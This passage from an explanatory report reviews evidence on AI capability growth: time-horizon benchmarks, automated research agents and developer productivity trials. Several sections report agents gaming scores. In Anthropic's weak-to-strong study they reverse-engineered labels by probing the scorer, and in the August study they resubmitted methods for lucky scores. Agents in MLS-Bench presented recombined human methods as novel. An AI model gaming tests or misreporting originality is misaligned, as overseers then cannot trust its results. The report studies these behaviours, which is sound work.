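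Kwa and colleagues ran into an error of this kind when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on that test, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same year. The likely cause is that SWE-bench's times are estimates of how long the work would take an engineer who already knows the code. These estimates may be especially low for the easy fixes, which would shorten the early models' measured horizons and make the growth look faster.

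How long a task takes a person depends heavily on how well they know the code. Kwa and colleagues had people and agents work on a small set of real repairs to METR's software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents did as well as their horizons predicted when task length was based on the contractors' times, but worse than predicted when it was based on the maintainers' times. A 16-hour horizon measured on contractors could therefore correspond to between one and three hours for someone who works on the project every day.

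### Tidy tasks and messy work

A computer can score every task in the original suite. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so the suite may favour the skills that developers have been able to train. Lee reports a similar objection, that the tasks are well defined and self-contained, unlike much of an engineer's job.

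Kwa and colleagues anticipated this and rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. The evidence is limited because even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically.

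*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* extends the objection with data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. It argues that agents there handle far shorter tasks than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolating the chart would predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October. This is clearly worse than METR's chart alone might suggest, which is a 50% success rate on tasks of 16 hours or more. The difference between contractors and maintainers could explain most of this gap. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their own code, a 50% horizon of around three hours is roughly what we would expect from METR's small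 experiment.

The evidence on growth is less favourable to the critics. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours. In October, they completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. Their success rate was higher on tasks twice as long, so the length they could manage at these modest rates had more than doubled in seven months. That fits either the old seven-month doubling time or a faster one. The critics' comparison shows slow growth at 80% success, over only four months. In real work, reliability may be lagging behind occasional success, whereas in METR's early results the two horizons grew together.

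### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research and development. The new suite addresses the shortage of long tasks and the doubts about tidy ones by adding tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue that capability is growing quickly while becoming harder to measure.

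If three people each attempted one month-long task, they would need about 500 hours in total, a fifth of all the human work behind the 2025 paper, and some of them would probably fail. METR therefore has to estimate the difficulty of such tasks instead of timing people on all of them. Estimates make it practical to extend the scale to longer tasks, but ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 gives some idea of how far an error in the human times could shift the results.

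Kinniment and colleagues use a capability index, which they call MCI, alongside the time horizon. In principle, an index needs no human completion times, and the ability scale of Ho and colleagues uses none. But a score on an index has no obvious meaning outside it, whereas most people can picture eight hours of work. An index also needs some tasks that the best models still fail, so it doesn't remove the need for harder tests.

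According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

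The split may be because reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which a program can supply for code and mathematics. The method is much harder to apply to choosing a new research direction, where success may be ill-defined or take months to confirm. If this is the main cause, the fast growth since 2024 may not extend to the parts of a researcher's job that are harder to check. Kapoor, who had declared CORE-Bench solved a year earlier, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

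However, two tasks are limited evidence about judgement. The test-design result is also all-or-nothing, so models could improve a great deal before they produced a design that METR's staff would use.

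## Can agents do research when nobody has specified the method?

METR's evidence about judgement comes from only two tasks, but other researchers have studied the question more closely. The owner of the image model that does badly on winter photos could tell an agent to raise its accuracy on those photos by any means. The agent would have to find a method, but it could check every attempt against a score. If the owner instead asked why the model fails in winter, the agent would also have to decide what evidence would answer the question. By the summer of 2026, agents were getting better results than experienced researchers on a few real problems where they had a score to improve, but when given an open question, they were still producing papers that experts rejected.

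### Papers that got past reviewers

Early attempts to automate the whole research process aimed to produce papers. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, released a system called the AI Scientist in 2024 and a second version in 2025. The second version generated an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a short paper, without needing a code template. Sakana submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, where the reviewers did not know who had written them. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that a paper by its system Zochi was accepted into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language research. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

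*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) considers such acceptances weak evidence because peer review is unreliable. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

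Generating papers is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If a weak paper has a one-in-five chance of acceptance, at least one of three will be accepted about half the time, and at least one of twenty almost always. Sakana had one of three papers accepted, at a workshop. That showed an agent could produce something that looked like a paper to a busy reviewer, but it couldn't show how often the research was sound.

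### Beating the published record

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' results with published scores, which are a more consistent standard than reviewers' opinions. Its 20 tasks come from 17 machine-learning papers and include rating how similar two sentences are and solving arithmetic word problems. The agent gets the problem, the data, the scoring rule and 24 hours on one H200 graphics processor. It has no starter code and isn't told the best published score or the method that achieved it.

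Agents beat the best human result on 4 tasks and fell short on the other 16. The 4 wins are somewhat less impressive given how many attempts the agents had. Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold, with at least ten runs of each on every task, or about 140 attempts per task. Only 1.58% of the results beat the human record, and on average 55% of submissions were valid.

To average such different tasks, they measure how far the agent has reduced the error, on the same kind of logarithmic scale that RE-Bench uses for running time:

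score = log(worst error ÷ agent's error) / log(worst error ÷ record error)

If the worst agent gets 50% of answers wrong and the record-holder 5%, an agent that gets 20% wrong scores 0.40. The best agents' average score was also 0.40. The scaffold again made a large difference. GPT-4o scored 0.06 with a single attempt at a solution and 0.31 when the scaffold let it search for improvements.

AIRS-Bench came out in February 2026, but the models it tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, were already old by then. Its results are a useful baseline for measuring later agents but weak evidence of what the best agents of 2026 could do.

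### Inventing a method or tuning one

An agent can beat a record without a new idea by training for longer, using a bigger model or adjusting settings until the score rises. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this. Each of its 140 tasks lets the agent change only one component of a machine-learning system, such as the training objective or the optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters). The number of passes through the data stays within a protected range, and the evaluator rejects any model that exceeds a size limit.

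The agent also sees complete code for at least three strong human methods. Before accepting a task, Lyu and colleagues rebuilt each method inside the part of the program that agents may edit and checked that it performed as published. Otherwise, the editing limit could rule out good methods and make agents look less capable than they are.

The weakest human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. If the human methods range from 60% to 80% accuracy and the limit is 100%, an agent that reaches 90% scores 75. Each method has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets, and the final score is the geometric mean across them. Scores of 60, 60 and 5 have an ordinary average of 42 but a geometric mean of 26, so a method can't make up for failing in one setting by doing well in the others.

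| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human method | – | 42.6 |

The human figure is below 50 mainly because the best method in one setting often isn't the best in another. The comparison is demanding because the human methods are the best that whole research communities had produced, while each agent could run only three tests before submitting. Opus 4.6 still beat the human average in robotics and in optimization.

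More attempts didn't solve the problem. When Lyu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro many more samples or rounds of experiments, its scores on the simpler tasks rose but soon levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, its scores stayed below the best human method. An evolutionary search that kept and altered the best programs did well in the visible settings but got worse in a hidden one.

Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been given and presented the result as new. Agents rarely added new components, and usually didn't explain why those components should help. The weaker models did better when the prompt asked them to tune an existing method instead of inventing one. The prompt made little difference for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

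Another experiment tested how well agents plan their own experiments. On five tasks about training language models, Lyu and colleagues replaced two of the three full-sized tests with an equal amount of computing time, which the agent could divide among smaller trial runs. AI companies often work this way because testing on a small model first can prevent an expensive mistake. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the computing time for trial runs. Most of the other agents did worse, which suggests that they struggled to choose informative experiments as well as to think of methods.

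### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic reported a much more impressive result in April 2026. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which researchers train a capable model using only the judgements of a less capable one. It stands in for a future AI safety problem in which people may have to supervise systems more capable than they are. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) used a model with half a billion parameters to teach one with four billion. The student had to learn which of two chat replies people preferred, although its teacher often got this wrong.

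Success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 23% of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 97%.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% for about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum. One of their simpler methods recovered 68% by training the student first on the half of the data where the teacher was most confident, then on all of it at a lower learning rate.

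The human baseline is limited. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adapting published methods, while the agents could try anything. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the problem is unusually well suited to automation because it has one objective measure of success.

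Human direction made a difference too. Each agent began with a vague suggestion from the researchers, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had. The agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow of proposing, planning and coding. When they could choose their own steps, they tended to run a small experiment first and start full training only if it worked.

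The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could arrive at methods that worked only on that test. Some also cheated. One worked out the correct labels by changing a single answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a mathematics version of the problem, another noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries.

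The better evidence comes from trying the methods on other problems. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, still twice the human baseline. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one method with a simple way of scoring answers, so the approach may still work on large models. But the method was evidently partly specific to the two small models the agents had worked with.

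### Fixing known faults in a model's behaviour

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic presents as building on the April project. It deals with a broader set of problems, covering ten ways in which models behave against their developers' intentions. These include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

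For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five public tests. A separate check rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and the agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen.

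The human comparison was larger than in April. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults, from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

But the researchers had to submit an idea without trying it, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The 6.4 hours also mean that the agents' early ideas were usually no better than the best of about four human ones. The result shows the value of being able to test many ideas more clearly than it shows that the agents had better ideas.

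The agents' choice of methods fits that reading. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods shared one basic approach, and on power-seeking, 95% did. Both approaches were already common in the literature.

Starting from human ideas didn't help this time. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either. This seems to contradict the April result, where different starting points helped a great deal. The August agents began with a shared survey of earlier research, which may have given them what the human suggestions had provided before. They also ran on a newer model.

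The August study also came closer to real products. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. This was a much better result than April's half-point gain. However, the agent had used that same audit to improve its data, so the score is weak evidence about faults the audit doesn't cover.

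A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from these attempts. Such checks are possible because the tests existed before the agents started. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research has no such tests, so automated work could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice.

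### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues devised a test for research that has no ready-made score. They gave an agent a central question from each of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, so it couldn't look up the answers. An author from each paper, who had already spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's work as a conference submission.

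One question was about the personas language models can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to design a detector, for models that work with tables, that flags when new data no longer resemble the data a model has learned from. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, and rented graphics processors.

On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the persona paper got 2 and the detector paper got 1.

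The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' success fits the near-perfect scores that agents had reached at reproducing published results.

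The agents also started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but gave up on them too quickly. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, after small tests on artificially altered data. It spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

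The agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, not by changing their approach. They could consult AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Both agents still stopped with days left and more than half of their model budget unspent, when a person would probably have tried something else.

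Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well as the AI reviewers. The result therefore doesn't show that AI reviewers can judge papers and so provide the score that open research lacks.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. The instructions required a paper, which may have pushed an agent with nothing to report towards a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, the graders' complaints were specific, and a non-expert could have spotted some of the failures, such as both papers exceeding the page limit.

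A weak scaffold could be another explanation, so they repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset, but it too failed to run large enough experiments or contribute anything new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

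The August study of alignment failures also used Opus 4.8, so a newer model doesn't explain the difference between success and rejection. The difference probably comes from the tasks. An agent fixing sycophancy learned within about an hour whether an idea had helped, and its team could succeed even if 149 of 150 ideas failed. The detector agent had to judge for itself whether a failed experiment meant the idea was bad or the experiment was too small.

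Conference acceptance is another all-or-nothing measure. In pilot runs with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the papers were so poor that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send them to the graders. The later papers were better but were still rejected. Repeating the test with successive models, and scoring each part of the work separately, would show whether judgement is gradually improving even while the papers are still being rejected.

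### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement one decision at a time. *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on sessions from early 2026 in which Anthropic researchers used Claude to investigate problems such as a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher's choice of direction had led the session astray. It showed each model only the work up to that point and asked it to propose the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

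Opus 4.5 (November 2025) won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview (April 2026) won 64%. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time.

Winning more than half of these comparisons doesn't show that the model chooses better than the researcher, because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had made a mistake. Suppose two equally good researchers, Anna and Ben, each have a 70% chance of picking the right path at every fork in a project, independently of each other. Ben would make the better choice at 70% of the forks where Anna went wrong and at none of the forks where she was right, even though their judgement is equally good.

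A fair comparison would need a random sample of decisions. If s is the share of moments at which researchers go astray, the model's overall rate of better suggestions would be roughly:

overall rate = s × 64% + (1 − s) × 20%

If researchers go astray 10% of the time, the model would be ahead 24% of the time. It would be ahead more than half the time only if they went astray more than two-thirds of the time, which seems unlikely for professionals. This calculation is rough because Anthropic gives the 20% for its models in general and many ordinary decisions may fit neither group.

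The selection distorts comparisons between models much less, since all of them were tested on the same 129 moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is about 17 more wins in five months. Each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so this is reasonable but not strong evidence of progress, and two values are too few to show whether the progress was steady. The judge could also have contributed to the rise by favouring the way newer Claude models write, although the low score on the well-chosen moments shows that it didn't simply favour Claude over people.

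A researcher would find such suggestions hard to use, because they can do harm if she hasn't taken a wrong turn, and she doesn't know at the time whether she has. The judge could identify wrong turns because it was shown how the session ended. The test also covers only one step at a time, after somebody has chosen the problem. The agents in the NeurIPS experiments failed at the larger decision of whether to abandon an approach and start again.

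## Do trials with working developers show the same growth?

Most of the tests described so far measure agents working on their own. Trials with working developers measure uplift, which is how much more people produce with AI than without it. These trials cover general software work, such as fixing bugs in a browser tool, so they are only indirect evidence about machine-learning engineering. But they account for things most benchmarks ignore, such as the time people spend checking what an agent has written. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about deploying and governing AI.

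The first well-known trials tested GitHub Copilot, which originally suggested code as a developer typed. According to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), developers in a laboratory experiment finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster with an AI assistant. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, those with an assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most.

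### METR's trial with experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid two weaknesses of this earlier work. The JavaScript task was to write a basic web server, which probably resembled a lot of code in the model's training data. The field experiments counted pull requests, the batches of changes that developers submit for review. A developer can submit more of these by splitting the same work into smaller batches.

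For its own trial, METR recruited 16 developers to do work they already wanted to do on large open-source projects. They had contributed to these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, of up to two hours each, and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including any changes that reviewers asked for. The result is the percentage change in time:

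change = average time with AI / average time without AI − 1

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. In the raw averages, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer, but those tasks also happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. After correcting for this, Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

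In the trial, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, though nearly everyone had expected AI to save time. The developers' forecasts implied 76 minutes, and those of outside experts in economics and machine learning implied 61 or 62. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes. They had predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

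### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way on the other nine. These findings are tentative because the trial was too small to test the explanations separately.

The evidence supports five factors. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complicated, and much of what a contributor needs to know about them isn't written down. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. Screen recordings show that when they used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and spent the time saved writing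 prompts, waiting for answers and checking them.

Some of the obvious objections to the slowdown result are weak. Most developers used similar editors with and without AI, and these developers were still slower with AI. Developers mostly used leading models of the time, and the recordings showed few cases of cheating. Lack of practice is harder to rule out. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours, but a better way of using the models might still have helped.

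One participant maintains jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in over a million lines of code. He did 19 tasks on weekends over about a month, nine of them with AI. The agents ignored conventions that were plain from neighbouring test files, so he had to keep checking their work and rewriting his instructions. Gemini kept adding a constant that doesn't exist in the web standard, apparently because older parts of the standard have similar ones. He expected to solve one performance problem in half an hour, but it took over four hours with AI. He also misjudged how long tasks would take without AI, so this overrun is weak evidence that AI slowed him down. He found repetitive work more engaging with an agent but didn't think it went faster. If work that feels easier also seems shorter, that may partly explain why the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

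METR's time horizons make the slowdown less surprising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, based mostly on how long tasks took people who were new to the code. Going by METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers, an hour of a newcomer's work might take a maintainer only 3 to 12 minutes, while the tasks in the trial took two hours on average. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of such a task right, but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a person still had to spend time finishing the job.

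### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
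| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the results show returning developers' time with AI falling from 119 minutes to 82 in less than a year, on a task that takes 100 minutes without AI. Steady improvement in the tools could have turned the slowdown into a speedup, but two trials can't show whether the change was gradual. The second trial also doesn't establish a speedup, because both of its intervals include zero.

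METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

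Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six would take 95 minutes each and four would take 40. If all ten enter the trial, the average time with AI is 73 minutes, a saving of 27%. If the developer withholds the four tasks that AI would speed up most, the measured saving falls to 5%, even though a fair coin toss still decides which of the submitted tasks are done with AI.

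This kind of selection can also hide growth. Suppose that a year earlier, AI could do only two of the ten tasks in 40 minutes each, and the other eight took 95 minutes each, for a true saving of 16%. If a developer withheld the 40-minute tasks in both years, two in the first and four in the second, the trial would measure a 5% saving each time, even though the true saving had risen to 27%.

Other problems arose after the coin toss. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI would be too short. Other developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they struggled to say how long the first task had taken. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI than the trial shows, but it can't tell how much more.

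METR published the data, and the blogger TFD used it to look for differences between tasks and between developers in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). Across the whole sample, AI reduced the time tasks took by 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers therefore had some idea of where AI would help, which makes it more plausible that the tasks they withheld would have shown larger gains. The developer who benefited most saved an estimated 25%.

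TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the sample, and that the missing ones resembled those in the sample that gained most. This raised the overall saving to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. The true saving could still be higher. If developers held back tasks that AI would have cut from 20 hours to 2, the sample may contain no similar tasks.

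### Felt speed and measured speed

Surveys avoid the problem of finding people who will work without AI, but they rely on self-assessment, which was inaccurate in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

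AI can speed up tasks more than it increases the value of the work, because people take on extra tasks once they become quick to do. A researcher might have an agent build an interactive display of her data in twenty minutes, when she would never have spent the two days needed to build it herself. The task goes much faster, but the display is only a convenience for her project.

The respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The starting figure is doubtful. In the first METR trial, developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but it had actually slowed them down. The survey's 1.3 for the same spring is close to that mistaken estimate. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so the two results may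 not conflict. If people overestimate AI's help by a similar factor every year, the growth they report could still be about right, but nobody has checked whether they do.

METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also reviewed the seven people with the highest answers, each of whom had given at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

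In a separate analysis, METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of seven staff members using Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. By this measure, AI made people 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the real gain, because people use agents for tasks where they expect a benefit and sometimes do work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, skippable work made up about 47% of the estimated time.

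The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one or a little more. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may understate what people gain from running agents in parallel.

### Twice as many pull requests

Company records cover many more people than the trials and follow them for longer, but AI use in them isn't randomly assigned. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing each of 16,223 Microsoft engineers' own output across different weeks. For the same amount of coding time, they completed an estimated 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks they used Copilot most than in weeks they didn't use it.

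*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, following 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no token limits on its AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, a 2.09-fold increase.

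AI may not explain all of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month. This gave a more cautious estimate of the gain, 1.46 times. Two other statistical methods estimated the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero. Those methods count the company's rapid rise in early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI, so they probably understate a gain that grows with use.

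Although the company had made pull requests a target, developers probably didn't game it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't show that the added code was useful.

Individual developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then grew gradually to 1.51 times its earlier level after three months and 1.99 times after nine. The later growth could reflect practice, better models or both. The data can't separate the effect of new models from the general upward trend. The share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. But when He and colleagues tested whether output jumped with new models, an invented release in August 2025, when no new model came out, had as large an apparent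 effect as the real ones.

Gains depended more clearly on the age of the code than on the developer's seniority. AI adoption raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. This fits the first METR trial, where AI slowed experienced developers on large, mature projects. It also suggests that an engineer setting up a new experiment might gain more than one maintaining an old training system, though He and colleagues didn't study machine-learning teams separately.

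### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared successive generations of AI coding tools using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They measured activity in commits, which are saved sets of related changes. Tools that complete code as people type raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to about 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. The effects also tracked the timing of major model launches, so on this evidence better AI increased activity.

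But the gains were much smaller for finished software:

| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a packaged version of a program for people to use. Before it can go out, somebody has to decide what belongs in it, review the changes and check that they work together. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people can't easily replace that effort with more code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. For a single stage that gives code and human effort equal weight, their kind of formula becomes:

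output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, doubling code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Increasing code tenfold raises output by 26%, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows how a large improvement in writing code can produce a small increase in finished software.

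He and colleagues found that human reviewers became a bottleneck in the company they studied. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers had to reverse didn't increase, which is reassuring, although this measure wouldn't catch every defect. *Vibe Coding* (2026), however, describes a panel of 22,000 developers in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

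A count of releases misses some of the benefit of coding agents, because work can be useful without ever being released. In a survey for *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), prototypes and experiments made up 23% of coding-agent use and internal tools another 20%. Respondents often used agents for jobs they would otherwise have put off. In research, a prototype may even be the main product. Demirer and colleagues, however, found that although more new apps appeared in major app stores, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

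These studies don't settle how much a stronger model helps someone who already uses AI. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that earlier field experiments compared having AI with not having it. It found that models with higher scores did not get more work done. This conflicts with the pattern Demirer and colleagues found, although they compared whole generations of tools, so the models and the software around them changed together.

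### Trials closer to machine-learning research

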